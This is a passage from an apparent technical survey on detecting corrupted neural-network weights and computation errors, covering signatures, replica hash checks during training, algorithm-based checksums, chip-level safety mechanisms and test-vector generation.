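Design B misses every flip of the sign bit, which changes an 8-bit weight more than any other flip. A flip in bit 6 changes the total by 64, so the nearest multiple changes from even to odd or the reverse. A sign flip changes the total by 128, or two steps of 64, so whether the multiple is even or odd does not change. Doubling the step size lets Design B detect sign flips, but detection falls to 52% for bit 6 and 24% for bit 5. Rahaman and colleagues therefore recommend Design A.

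Design A's code covers 126 of the 128 bits in a block, leaving out the lowest bits of two weights. A flip in either of those bits should go undetected, so the 100% score for bit 0 presumably comes from flips in the other 14 weights. A flip in an uncovered bit would change its weight by only one step.

Design A adds 0.41% to the accelerator's area and does not slow it down. Storing the same check bits separately would make the weights take up 10.94% more memory. The adjusted weights gave the same accuracy as the originals on 1,000 images.

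Both checkers raise an alarm but do not repair the weights. The researchers also built a version of Design A that corrects up to two flips, but rejected it. When a block had three flips, this version silently wrote wrong values 47% of the time. It would also have needed a buffer as large as the entire weight file.

A separate error-correcting code, implemented in software, repairs the weights. It protects the top few bits of weights in the layers where flips do the most damage, and stores its check bits in other layers. With 12% of the bits in the protected layers flipped, ResNet-18 classified 93.06% of small images correctly, compared with 95.09% with no flips. Accuracy fell to 89.34% when the same share of bits also flipped in the layers that hold the check bits.

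Rahaman and colleagues choose which layers to protect by flipping bits in each layer and measuring the loss of accuracy. Their choice therefore depends on inputs, which a signature is supposed to avoid, and a layer whose weights the test images rarely exercise will seem unimportant. The hardware checker does not have this problem because it covers every layer.

### How often to check, and where

A fault that appears just after one check stays undetected until the next. If a system checks its weights every hour, a fault at a random moment goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. In that time, a camera running at 30 frames per second sends the network 54,000 pictures. At the speed reported above, hashing a 14-gigabyte model once a minute would take about 1.3% of the time. A smaller device can spread out the work by checking one block at a time.

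Frequent checks also reduce aliasing, because a sum always detects the first flip in a group if the check runs before a second flip can cancel it.

A weight can also change after it has passed the check. A hash of the file on disk does not detect changes to the copy in the processor's memory, and a check of main memory misses a flip in an on-chip buffer. RADAR reduces this risk by checking each group of weights just before the processor uses it. The SANAI checker is even closer to the multipliers, but it lets the weights through while it checks them. The network may already have used a wrong weight by the time the checker reports it, so the system has to discard or repeat that inference.

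Reading the weights can miss a defect in the memory, because a stuck cell doesn't change the signature while the correct bit matches the stuck value. To find such a cell before it corrupts a weight, a test has to write both 0 and 1 to it and read each back.

### When the reference is wrong

A signature cannot reveal a weight that was already wrong when the reference signature was made, so it is best to make the reference as early as possible, from the file that the developers tested, and to send it with the weights. A device that computes its own reference after loading the weights will miss any error from the transfer.

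Even a published file may be mislabelled. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) studied how language models develop, using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The study hashed every checkpoint and required all the hashes to be different. The check failed for Pythia-2.8B, a widely used model, because checkpoints labelled as the standard version were copies of those from a version trained on data without duplicates. The files had plausible sizes and loaded normally, so ordinary checks did not reveal the mistake. Comparing each file with its own published hash would not have revealed it either, because the files were intact.

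The stored signature can also develop a fault. In RADAR, the signatures for ResNet-18 make up about 0.05% of the protected data, so about one random flip in 2,000 would hit a signature instead of a weight. This would raise a false alarm, and the system would set 512 correct weights to zero. Keeping several copies of the signatures, or protecting them with an error-correcting code, makes this unlikely. With a hash of all the weights, the system can also decide whether the weights or the signature is wrong.

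Some changes to the stored bits are intentional. Converting a network from FP32 to INT8 changes every weight, so the old signature no longer applies. Even rearranging the weights to suit a particular processor changes a hash of the file. *Lagged Coupling* hashed the weights rather than the whole file, which avoids false differences from the file format. SANAI also changes some weights when it inserts its check bits, so any hash has to be computed after that step.

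A new signature made after a conversion can reveal later faults in the converted weights, but it does not show that the conversion was correct. One way to check the conversion is to repeat it from the trusted original on a second machine and compare the results. This works only if the conversion always produces the same bits, and it would not find a bug in the conversion program.

### Weights that change during training

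During training, the weights change at every step, so there can be no fixed reference to compare them with. Large training runs can often compare copies of the network instead. In data-parallel training, many groups of processors each hold a copy, called a replica, and work on different examples. Each replica calculates a list of numbers, called the gradient, that describes how its weights should change. The replicas average their gradients and all apply the same update, so if they started with the same weights, they should still agree on every bit afterwards.

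Replicas can check that their weights match by exchanging hashes instead of billions of weights. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two large language models, describes such checks at regular intervals. The checks are mainly for finding processors that silently make arithmetic errors, which the error-correcting codes in memory do not cover. In one example, a faulty machine produced gradients as large as about a million. It had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs because the activations in those runs were smaller.

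The hashes also exposed software bugs. In one case, the program that saves checkpoints had left some of the optimizer's settings in 64-bit format on one replica and 32-bit format on the others. The resulting differences were small but would have slowly made the replicas diverge.

With three or more replicas, the system can also look for one that differs from the others. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (2025) describes software that does this for machines connected over a network. Each machine sends a hash of its weights to a coordinator, which identifies any outliers and has them fetch the correct weights from another machine. The software uses a fast non-cryptographic hash, which is reasonable for finding accidental differences.

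But the hashes can match even when the weights are wrong. If a processor makes an error after the gradients are averaged, only its own replica changes, so the hashes differ. An error before averaging makes the average itself wrong, and every replica applies the same wrong update. The hashes then match, just as the outputs of two networks match when they share a faulty weight store.

*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), a study of AI agents for biomedical research, includes training experiments that show this dilution. An error in one replica's gradient shrank in proportion to the number of replicas, so it was a quarter as large with eight replicas as with two. The experiments also show that comparing losses (the error that training tries to reduce) is a poor substitute for comparing weights. In one run on eight processors, all 63 recorded losses matched a reference run's bit for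 bit, but 30,411 parameters differed. All 1,017 predictions also differed when the researchers compared them at higher precision.

Finding an error that has spread to every replica requires a check on the calculation. In *TrainSDC* (2026), such checks flagged 71% of the faults injected into a one-billion-parameter Llama model before the weight update, and 63% in a smaller Qwen model. Another option is to repeat the step, as in the system described in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report, which immediately reruns any training step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums of intermediate values from each device. On earlier large runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours.

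These comparisons need calculations that give exactly the same bits each time. Without that, rounding differences make healthy replicas diverge, and every check raises an alarm. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists strict repeatability among the features that help engineers test the machines and detect failures. The Laguna developers had to switch parts of their optimizer to routines that always add numbers in the same order.

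Software may have to run more slowly to give repeatable results. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports on a training job with about 32,000 processors, in which numerical problems and silent data corruption caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total. To find the servers responsible, the engineers run the same short training job on individual servers and compare the results. For these tests, they turn off several optimizations that speed up training.

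Common training software includes replica checks, but developers may have to turn them on. Fixstars' *List of Megatron-LM Acceleration Options*, a guide to a widely used training library, lists a setting that controls how often replicas compare their weight hashes. The setting has no value by default, so the library does not compare them.

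## Can the computation be checked as well as the memory?

Some errors can be found only by checking the computation, because a signature of the stored weights cannot reveal them. They include a weight corrupted on its way to the multiplier, a wrong product from the multiplier, a skipped instruction, and a weight read from the wrong address.

One way to check the computation is to run every calculation twice. A layer's weighted sums, which are the largest part of the work, can be checked with much less computation because they involve only multiplication and addition.

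### A checksum for one layer

Without the bias, output j of a layer is y_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i. Adding up all the outputs gives

Σ_j y_j = Σ_j Σ_i w_ij x_i = Σ_i x_i c_i, where c_i = Σ_j w_ij

Each c_i is the total of the weights that multiply input i. These totals do not depend on the input, so developers can compute them once and store them before deployment. During inference, the processor runs an algorithm-based checksum: it adds up the outputs, separately computes Σ_i x_i c_i, and checks that the two results agree. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the layer needs a million multiplications, and the check adds 1,000 more, plus about 2,000 additions.

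In the earlier example, neuron 1 has the weights (2, 3, −1) and neuron 2 has (1, 4, 2), so c = (3, 7, 1). The table shows what happens when neuron 1's second weight changes from 3 to 67 but c keeps its original values.

| Input | Outputs with the fault | Sum of the outputs | Σ_i x_i c_i | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 1) | (7, 6) | 13 | 13 | pass |
| (4, 1, 1) | (74, 10) | 84 | 20 | alarm |

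The gap of 64 for the second input is the error in neuron 1's output. In general, a weight that is wrong by δ changes the sum of the outputs by δ·x_k and does not change the other side. If x_k is zero, the two sides agree however large δ is, so the checksum misses the fault, just as a comparison of outputs would.

The checksum can catch errors that comparing final outputs misses, because the processor applies it before ReLU, pooling or the choice of a label can remove them. For example, if a fault changes a sum from −20 to −50, ReLU outputs 0 either way, but the checksum is off by 30.

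The checksum can miss errors that a comparison with a healthy copy would catch, because errors in different outputs can cancel. Suppose bit 6 flips in the third weight of both neurons, so that −1 becomes −65 and 2 becomes 66. For the input (4, 1, 1), the outputs are −54 and 74 instead of 10 and 10. They still add up to 20, so the checksum passes.

A second checksum that multiplies each output by its position catches this pair. The correct value of 1·y_1 + 2·y_2 is 10 + 20 = 30, and the faulty value is −54 + 148 = 94. Two checksums can also locate a single wrong output. With the original fault, the plain sum is 84 instead of 20 and the position-weighted sum is 94 instead of 30, so both are too high by 64. Dividing the second error by the first gives 1, so output 1 is wrong, and subtracting 64 from it restores the correct value.

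### Where the stored totals come from

The checksum can detect a wrong stored weight only if the totals c_i come from the correct weights. If the processor recomputes them after the 3 has become 67, the second total is 67 + 4 = 71. For the input (4, 1, 1), the check then compares 84 with 12 + 71 + 1 = 84 and passes. It will pass for every other input too, because both sides contain the same wrong weight. The check can still help find broken multipliers.

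Vacca, Ajmone and Sterpone's *RunSAFER* uses this kind of check on a grid of multipliers. Once the weights are in the grid, the chip sends special values through it that make each column add up its own weights. Separate circuits add up the same weights for comparison. The test takes three clock cycles, whatever the size of the grid, and can run in the middle of an inference. It detected all the simulated faults in which a signal was stuck at 0 or 1, and more than 94% of the faults injected into an FPGA version. But both totals come from the weights the grid received, so a weight that was already wrong in memory would pass.

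The check can also miss faults in the activations. Suppose the input changes from (4, 0, 1) to (4, 0, 9) before the layer starts. The outputs are then −1 and 22, which add up to 21, and Σ_i x_i c_i is also 12 + 0 + 9 = 21. The sums match because the layer multiplied the corrupted input correctly, so the activations need their own protection between layers.

### Biases and activation functions

Many programs add the bias during the weighted sum, so the sum of the outputs also includes the biases. *FT-CNN* (Zhao, Di and colleagues, 2020) subtracts the total of the biases before comparing the two sides. If this total is computed in advance, a later change to a bias triggers an alarm on every input.

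Activation functions are harder to check because they are not linear. If two sums are 5 and −3, their total is 2, but ReLU turns them into 5 and 0, which add up to 5. The checksum can therefore only cover the steps before ReLU, and ReLU needs a separate check, such as a second circuit that repeats it.

Redinbo (2023), in *Safe Use of Neural Networks*, instead approximates a smooth activation function with a Taylor series, a sum of powers of the input, and derives check values from that. For the weighted sums, Redinbo uses a more general form of the checksum. If Y is the list of inputs, W the matrix of weights and S = YW the list of outputs, the check compares

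S·P with Y·(WP)

where P is a fixed matrix with far fewer columns than W. A single column of ones gives the plain sum, and a column containing 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the sum weighted by position. More columns catch more combinations of errors but take more work.

Redinbo also applies the method to training, where a fixed signature doesn't work because the weights keep changing. Each training step adds a known correction U to the weights, so the new check values should be WP + UP. The program can compute UP from the quantities that produced the correction, without using the new weights. It then compares WP + UP with check values computed from the new weights. If it has kept WP from the previous step, the comparison should also reveal a weight that changed between steps. The tests of these codes were MATLAB simulations.

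### Checking convolutions

Software for image networks can compute a convolution in several ways, and it often picks the fastest for each layer. Older checksums work only when the software rearranges the data into two matrices and multiplies them. Zhao and colleagues base their checks on the definition of a convolution, so the checks do not depend on which method the software uses.

Suppose a layer applies M kernels to a batch of N images. Let D_n be the activations from image n and W_m be kernel m, and let ⊗ stand for convolution. Then

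(Σ_n D_n) ⊗ (Σ_m W_m) = Σ_n Σ_m (D_n ⊗ W_m)

The check compares the sum of all the layer's results with one extra convolution, between the sum of the images and the sum of the kernels. With 64 images and 256 kernels, the layer computes 16,384 convolutions and the check adds one. The check compares each position in the output grid separately, so errors at different positions cannot cancel each other.

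This check runs on every convolution. If the check fails, the software tries a series of slower checksums that locate and correct the wrong results. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on four image networks with photographs from ImageNet. When no errors occurred, the method added less than 4% to AlexNet's running time and less than 8% to YOLOv2's, with the other two networks in between. The older matrix checksum added 27.9% to 61.2%, because the matrices in these networks are small and far from square.

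A wrong weight stays in memory after the outputs are corrected, and it will cause the same mismatch the next time it multiplies a nonzero activation. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose also comparing the sum of the kernels in memory with the sum the software recorded earlier. If they differ, the software reloads the weights from the model file. In the two-neuron example, the second total in memory is 71 and the recorded one is 7, so this comparison finds the fault without any input.

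The software has to compare the weights even when the outputs match, because a faulty weight doesn't affect the output while the activation it multiplies is zero. The comparison also misses changes that cancel out, as any plain sum does. The pair of faults that turned −1 into −65 and 2 into 66 leaves the third total at 1, although a total weighted by position would change.

The researchers never put a wrong weight in memory, so their experiments do not show how well the comparison of weights works. They simulated a fault by overwriting a row or column of a layer's outputs with random errors. Their analysis also assumes at most one fault per convolution, since a layer takes a fraction of a second to run. This assumption suits brief disturbances, but wrong weights can build up in memory for months, so a layer may start with several.

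### Checksums built into a chip

The Texas Instruments patent application *Fault Detectable And Tolerant Neural Network* combines both comparisons in hardware. It describes a design but gives no measured detection rates.

The memory holds each matrix together with the totals of its rows and columns. As the chip loads the matrix, circuits add up the rows and columns again and compare them with the stored totals. If each neuron's weights form one row, the totals in the example look like this:

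| | Row totals | Column totals |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 4, 7 | 3, 7, 1 |
| Computed with the 67 | 68, 7 | 3, 71, 1 |

The totals for the first row and second column are both too high by 64, which identifies the second weight of neuron 1 as the faulty one. The chip subtracts 64 from 67 to recover the correct weight, 3. It does this before the multiplication, so the method works even when the activation is zero.

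The chip then uses the totals to predict the row and column sums of the product, and compares them with the actual sums after the multiplication. It does the same when it adds the products of smaller blocks to get the result of a large matrix multiplication. It then computes new totals for the layer's output and stores them for the next layer. Those totals would match even if the activation function had gone wrong, so the design runs that function on two or three identical circuits.

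According to the patent application, this design uses much less silicon than lockstep processing. The checksum circuits run alongside the main calculation, so the chip can process as many matrices per second as it could without them. In the version that corrects errors, each result arrives about 64 to 128 clock cycles later. A simpler version that only detects errors keeps one set of totals instead of two, and would miss errors that cancel out in those totals.

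The check on loading can also miss a fault. If a broken address line makes the chip load the wrong matrix along with that matrix's own totals, the totals still match, and the chip multiplies correctly using the wrong matrix.

### Comparing what the processor fetches

In a lockstep pair, the checker can compare the weights that the two cores read as well as the results they produce. Suppose each core has its own memory, and one memory contains the 67 where the other contains 3. For the input (4, 0, 1), both cores output (7, 6) because that weight has no effect on the result, but a checker on the memory lines raises an alarm because the cores fetch different values. If the cores share one memory, both fetch 67 and the checker detects no difference.

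The checker could also compare addresses and instructions. If one core skips an instruction, its next memory request will differ from the other core's, and the checker can report this before any wrong number appears. But this comparison won't detect a wrong program if both cores run it, because their instructions will match.

Comparing fetched weights is less effective on hardware that skips zeros. If the hardware reads the activations first and then loads only the weights that go with nonzero ones, neither core fetches the 67 for the input (4, 0, 1). Comparing fetches then misses the fault, just as comparing outputs does. The sparse language models of Cetin and colleagues work this way, as do mixture-of-experts models that load only the experts their router selects. A chip that loads a whole matrix before it starts multiplying still reads the faulty weight.

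### Checking that the right operations ran

A processor with only one core can compare its instructions with a record made in advance. Hailo, an Israeli company that designs chips for neural networks, has patented several such checks. *Layer control unit instruction addressing safety mechanism* (Baum, Seznayov and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit that runs a short program of low-level instructions for each layer. The software that prepares the network for the chip calculates how many instructions the program should execute. A counter tracks how many are executed during the run, and the chip raises an error if the two numbers differ.

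Counting instructions reveals when one was skipped, but not when a wrong one ran in its place. The patent therefore also describes a cyclic redundancy check over the instructions as they run, which catches wrong instructions and instructions in the wrong order. In a third variant, the chip checks that the instruction at a particular count, such as the 500th, is the expected one.

These checks show that the chip ran the intended program, but not that it carried out each instruction correctly. A broken multiplier does not change the list of instructions, and neither does a damaged weight, unless an instruction contains the weight.

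Other parts of the design protect the data. In *Cluster Interlayer Safety Mechanism In An Artificial Neural Network Processor*, Kaminitz, Baum and colleagues (2022) compute a cyclic redundancy check for each block of activations when a layer writes it to memory, and check it when the next layer reads it. This covers an activation that changes from 1 to 9 between layers. The next layer may read the data in a different order from the one it was written in, which would make a single check for the whole output awkward, so they compute a separate check for each group of eight neighbouring pixels, across all the channels, and store it as an extra channel.

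Baum and colleagues also describe using spare hardware to duplicate part of a network. The software that prepares the network assigns a layer, or part of one, to two separate sets of circuits and memory blocks. It aims to duplicate the layers where this reduces the failure rate most. The chip compares a cyclic redundancy check for each row of results instead of comparing every output, and with three or more copies it can take a majority vote. As with other comparisons of results, this method misses a faulty weight when the activation it multiplies is zero.

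The patents explain how these mechanisms work, but they do not report how many faults the mechanisms detect on a real chip.

### Looking for abnormal activations

Another approach is to run the network once and look for values that seem abnormal. *DOC* (Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Polytechnic University of Turin, adds up the activations after each convolutional layer and raises an alarm if the total is too high. The limit is the mean for healthy runs plus six standard deviations, calculated from the layer with the highest average total.

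They tested the method on ResNet-20, which sorts small pictures into ten classes. For each of 4,160 faults, they flipped a random bit in a randomly chosen FP32 weight, kept it flipped, and ran the network on 2,000 pictures that they had not used to set the limits. About 645 of the faults changed the label of at least one picture, and the other 84% or so changed none.

The activation totals caught 98.53% of the inferences in which a fault led to a wrong label. Yet they caught only 17.22% of the 645 dangerous faults. (The paper's abstract describes the hard cases as 1.4% of all critical faults, but the results show that this is a share of inferences.)

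The two figures are compatible because some faults cause far more wrong labels than others. A flip in the top exponent bit can make nearly every label wrong, and each wrong label adds to the first figure. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, each of the 111 or so faults that the activation totals caught gave the wrong label for about 1,600 of the 2,000 pictures, while each of the 534 they missed did so for about five. The missed faults are much more like those that stay hidden in an ordinary comparison of outputs.

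The Turin researchers added a second step to find hidden faults. If the scores of the top two classes are close, the system runs up to 21 test pictures with known answers.

| Check | Wrong answers caught | Dangerous faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Activation totals only | 98.53% | 17.22% |
| With 5 test pictures | 99.62% | 86.75% |
| With 21 test pictures | 99.67% | 92.50% |

About 5.5% of ordinary pictures trigger this step. With 21 test pictures, the system therefore runs an average of about 1.2 extra inferences per ordinary picture (21 × 0.055), which is more work than running the network twice. With five test pictures, the extra work is about 28%.

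Turco and colleagues count an alarm as a false positive if the fault did not change the label. Such alarms occurred in 1.04% of the inferences with a faulty weight. But the weight was wrong in each case, so these alarms were correct for someone who wants to find faulty weights.

### When the network's confidence decides

Some chips save energy with approximate multipliers, which give slightly wrong products by design. An exact checksum would raise alarms constantly on such a chip. For such chips, *EPSILON* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025) proposes recording statistics of the weights in each layer of a healthy network: the mean, the standard deviation, the quartiles and the pattern of zero and nonzero weights. Since these describe the weights and not the activations, they could in principle reveal a fault that no input has exercised.

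But the system compares the weights with the recorded statistics only when all of the network's exits have low confidence. The network has several exits, each of which can produce an answer before the later layers run. If any exit is confident enough, the system returns its answer and reports no fault. A wrong weight that multiplies zero does not lower the network's confidence, so it will not prompt a check, and neither will a confidently wrong answer.

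The published algorithm then flags a layer if its pattern of zero and nonzero weights has changed too much. Changing a 3 to 67 does not alter that pattern, since both are nonzero. In a flagged layer, the algorithm replaces each weight too far from the layer's mean with the nearest of a few typical values. This brings the layer closer to normal but does not recover the original weights.

Khalil and Hoque tested the method with very heavy damage, putting a stuck bit in 10%, 30% or 50% of a layer's weights. They placed the faults at four points in VGG16, an image classifier, and accuracy averaged 80.05% over the 12 tests. They report 76.19% for a similar network without the weight check, though the 12 figures they list for it average 72.9%. With half the weights in the first layer faulty, accuracy fell to 25.78% even with the check. The paper measures accuracy, not how many faults the method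 detected, so the results do not show whether it would find a single wrong weight.

The paper also derives an upper limit on the chance of missing a fault, exp(−α²/2p), where p is the share of weights that are faulty and α is the importance of the layer. One wrong weight barely changes the statistics of a large layer, yet the limit falls as p falls, which suggests that a single wrong weight in a million would almost never escape detection. The paper's worked example also contains an arithmetic error. For α = 0.7, p = 0.5 and four exits with a confidence threshold of 0.7, its formula for the total error gives 62%, not the 18.55% in the text.

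### Rounding and tolerance

The two sides of an algorithm-based checksum are equal in exact arithmetic, but they can differ in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every step. This rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In FP32, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216 because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, while adding 1 + 1 first and then adding the resulting 2 gives 16,777,218.

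A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units that work in parallel, then combines their partial results. The order of the additions can depend on the batch size, the processor model and the software version. Some programs also add the partial results in whatever order the units finish, so two fault-free runs on the same machine can differ in their last digits.

Fixing the order lets two copies of the same calculation be compared bit by bit, but it does not make a checksum exact. One side of the checksum multiplies each weight by its activation and then adds up the products. The other adds up the weights first and then multiplies. The two sides round differently even on a repeatable machine. Redinbo therefore allows a small difference in each comparison, as does any practical floating-point checksum.

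With a tolerance of τ, a wrong weight passes whenever |δ·x_k| is smaller than about τ. The check therefore misses the error for any activation whose magnitude is below about τ/|δ|, not just for activations of exactly zero. The table applies this to a BF16 weight of 0.5 with a tolerance of 0.05.

| The weight 0.5 becomes | Change in the weight | The fault passes if the activation is smaller than |
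|---|---|---|
| 1.7 × 10^38 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 3 × 10^−40 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.504 | 0.004 | about 13 |

A flip in the top exponent bit causes an alarm unless the activation is practically zero, while a flip in the lowest bit will probably never cause one. The faults in between matter most for networks that use SiLU, which produces many small activations.

Choosing the tolerance is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults. A network with 50 layers that processes 30 pictures a second, checking each layer once per picture, makes 5.4 million checks an hour. Even if rounding exceeds the tolerance in only one check in a million, that produces about five false alarms an hour. Designers therefore have a reason to set the tolerance well above the usual rounding error. Adding up more outputs in one checksum makes faults harder to distinguish from rounding, because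 the rounding errors accumulate while the error from a single wrong weight stays the same. Splitting a layer into smaller groups, each with its own checksum, makes the check more sensitive but adds computation.

A program that checks whether the difference is greater than τ won't raise an alarm if one side is NaN, because any such comparison with NaN is false. Programmers can avoid this by having the program raise an alarm unless the difference is at most τ.

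Integer networks don't need a tolerance. If a chip multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products in 32-bit registers, the sums are exact until it scales them back to 8 bits. The checksum is applied before that scaling, so the two sides should match to the last bit. They match even if a total overflows, as long as both sides wrap around in the same way. The check does need a wider multiplier, because the sum of 512 8-bit weights can take up 17 bits. Because the sums are exact, a weight that is off by one triggers an alarm as soon as it is multiplied by a nonzero activation, unless another error cancels it.

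## Can test inputs be chosen so that hidden faults show?

Everyday inputs may take a very long time to expose a wrong weight, so hardware testers choose inputs for the purpose. Such an input, called a test vector, must make the fault produce an error, and the error must reach a value that the tester compares with a known correct one.

To meet the first condition, the input must give the wrong weight a nonzero activation to multiply. To meet the second, the error must remain after ReLU, rounding and any other steps before the comparison. In the earlier example, the input (5, 1, 1) exposes the fault to a tester who reads the scores, but not to one who reads only the label.

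A fault can change a neuron's sum on every input and still be hard to find. In a fully binary network, every weight and activation is +1 or −1, so a wrong weight always changes the sum by 2. But the next step keeps only the sign of the sum, which removes the error unless the sum was close to zero. When Ahmed and Tahoori flipped 20% of the weights in a binary image classifier, the values reaching its final layer had much the same distribution as before.

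### Testing one layer directly

The simplest test vector for a single layer is all ones. Each neuron then returns the sum of its weights (plus its bias, if it has one), so the two neurons in the example should return 4 and 7. If 67 replaces the 3, neuron 1 returns 68.

The output now reflects only the sum of the weights, so the earlier pair of faults cancels and goes undetected. A second input vector, (1, 2, 3), exposes the pair because neuron 1 returns −59 instead of 5.

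Errors δ_i in one neuron's weights go undetected by a set of test vectors only if Σ_i δ_i x_i is zero for every vector in the set. A layer with n inputs therefore needs n suitable vectors to rule out every combination of errors. One such set consists of vectors with a single 1, each in a different position, and zeros elsewhere. For example, the vector (0, 1, 0) returns 3 and 4, the second weight of each neuron. A layer with 1,000 inputs would need 1,000 of these vectors, whereas a single vector of ones detects any one wrong weight.

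Unlike a signature computed from memory, this test uses the same registers and multipliers as the network, so it can find a broken multiplier or a damaged on-chip copy of a weight. But the tester must be able to feed the layer directly and read its sums before rounding and ReLU.

### Four tests for a grid of multipliers

Some chips can run tests that reveal hidden faults with little extra hardware. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* describes a test for a grid of multipliers that handles networks in which at most two of every four consecutive weights are nonzero. Each unit of the grid stores only those two weights, each with an index that selects one of four incoming activations. The activations move left to right, and the sums accumulate down each column. A layer's weights rarely fit in the grid at once, so the chip loads them in blocks called tiles and runs the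 test after each load.

In test 1, every activation is 1 and each column starts its sum at 0, so the column outputs the sum of its weights. The chip then adds the negative of the correct sum, so a healthy column gives 0.

In test 2, every activation is −1 and the sum starts at −1. If the weights add up to V, the column outputs −V − 1, which in two's complement is V with every bit flipped. The chip adds the correct sum of the weights to this output, and a healthy column gives −1, which is all ones in binary. Every output bit should take both values across the two tests, so a bit stuck at either value causes an error in one of them.

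The table applies both tests to a column that should hold the weights 2, 3 and −1.

| Column | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 4 − 4 = 0 | −5 + 4 = −1 |
| 3 has become 67 | 68 − 4 = 64 | −69 + 4 = −65 |
| Output bit worth 8 stuck at 1 | 12 − 4 = 8 | −5 + 4 = −1 |

The results also help locate the fault. With a wrong weight, the two column outputs, 68 and −69, are bitwise complements, and so are the final results, 64 and −65. With a stuck output bit, the column outputs are 12 and −5, which are not complements, and this suggests that the fault is in the output register or the arithmetic that feeds it. If the column outputs are complements but the final results are not, the fault is in the adder that makes the comparison. Vacca and colleagues had already used this pair of tests on grids that store every weight.

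A wrong index does not show up in these tests, because all four activations are the same. Test 3 therefore feeds each unit the activations 1, 2, 3 and 4. A weight of 3 for the fourth activation should add 12 to the sum, but it adds 9 if a faulty index selects the third activation.

Test 4 checks for faults in the registers that pass activations along. A wrong activation may travel past several columns before one of them selects it. The chip therefore overrides the indices for one clock cycle, so that the first column uses the first activation in each group, the second column uses the second, and so on, repeating every four columns. A wrong activation then causes an error in every fourth column. The fault lies in one of the four columns just before the first error, but the test cannot identify the exact unit.

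The four tests take four clock cycles per tile. They added between 0.5% and 2% to the running time of three image networks, and the extra circuits took up 3% of the area of an 8 × 8 grid. In simulations of all single stuck-at faults in the circuit, the tests detected about 94% of the faults with each network. With ResNet50, coverage rose from 88.7% after the first layer because each new tile contains different weights and exercises different parts of the multipliers. It levelled off at about 94% by the seventh layer.

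Most of the missed faults are in parts of the multipliers that the loaded weights never exercise. The researchers argue that a tile that passes will almost certainly give correct outputs until the chip loads the next tile. This may be too confident because the tests use only the activations −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and real activations take many other values. The researchers plan to add a few random vectors to reach more of the circuit.

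The tests find a weight that was already wrong in memory only if the correct sums were computed from a trusted copy of the weights. Each column of the 8 × 8 grid holds 16 weights of 16 bits, so storing a plain sum and a position-weighted sum of 32 bits each would add 25% to the memory for weights. In a grid with 128 rows, the two sums would add less than 2%.

### Why a whole network is harder to test

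Often the tester can only give the network an ordinary input, such as a picture, and read its answer. The earlier layers determine which activations reach a weight, and some combinations may be impossible. For example, if one activation is ReLU(p − q) and another is ReLU(q − p), at least one of them is always zero, so no picture can give the next layer a vector of ones. The later layers can also remove a faulty weight's error before it reaches the answer.

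Changing the network during the test can help expose hidden faults. In *Detecting hard synapses faults in artificial neural networks*, Krcma, Kotasek and Lojda check one weight at a time. They choose a path from an input to an output that runs through the weight, set the other weights on the path to 1, and set all the weights off the path to some constant. The weight being tested keeps its value, so they can calculate what the output should be. If the output is wrong, they repeat the test along other paths, and conclude that the weight is faulty only if all of them give wrong outputs.

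The researchers tried this on a small network with sigmoid activation functions, injecting one fault per trial. With the off-path weights at zero, the method found between none and all of the faults in 100 trials, depending on the input values. With those weights at −0.01, it found at least 61 in every set of 100. The failures came mostly from saturation, because a sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 even when its input sum is zero, and many such outputs can push later neurons to the flat ends of their range. Replacing the sigmoids with linear functions during the test should largely prevent this, but the researchers did not try it.

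The method is also slow, since even this network has 1,568 connections to test. Afterwards, the system has to restore all the weights from a correct copy. Comparing the weights with that copy is a much easier way to find a flipped bit, so the method is more useful for finding broken hardware.

### Choosing test pictures

A simpler approach tests the network with a reference picture, without modifying the network. Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks*, store the picture and the probabilities that a fault-free network gives for all 1,000 classes. The system regularly runs the picture again and raises an alarm if any probability differs. They report that this typically detects more than 96% of faults. Small errors are much easier to detect by comparing 1,000 probabilities than by comparing one label.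 But a single picture leaves many activations at zero, so it does not test the weights that multiply them.

If the tester can see only labels, the choice of pictures matters more. *Safety Grading in DNNs. Innovation in Verification* (Murphy, 2024) describes an experiment from *Toward Functional Safety of Systolic Array-Based Deep Learning Hardware Accelerators*, a paper by researchers at Intel and UT Dallas. The researchers simulated a 256 × 256 grid of multipliers running a network with three hidden layers, and injected faults that made it misclassify 5% of pictures. Ten random pictures detected 25% of the faults. The researchers then picked the ten pictures for which the fault-free network's highest score was lowest, and these detected all the faults.

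The poor result for random pictures is not surprising. If a fault changes the label of one picture in 20, ten independent pictures have only a 40% chance of including one whose label changes.

Pictures that the network classifies with low confidence are better at exposing faults because a small error can change their label. Suppose a flip in bit 2 turns neuron 1's weight of 3 into 7. For the input (1, 1, 1), the scores change from 4 and 7 to 8 and 7, so the label changes. For (1, 1, 3), they change from 2 and 11 to 6 and 11, so the label stays the same. The flip adds 4 to the first score in both cases, but the original scores were 3 apart for the first input and 9 apart for the second.

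Low confidence does not make a zero activation nonzero, however. The method helps errors change the label, and it worked here on faults that already caused misclassifications. The faults were also in the multipliers, which every layer uses, so each one could affect many calculations. A single wrong weight that multiplies zero on most pictures would be much harder to detect. The researchers got similar results with a larger network and more pictures, but it is unclear from Murphy's account whether ten pictures would be enough for tasks with many more classes, such as those in cars.

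### Generating test patterns

Testers can also create inputs instead of selecting them. Moussa, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, in *Compact Test Pattern Generation For Multiple Faults In Deep Neural Networks*, a 2023 conference paper, start with a list of random fault patterns, each of which damages many weights at once. A program then searches for the input x that solves

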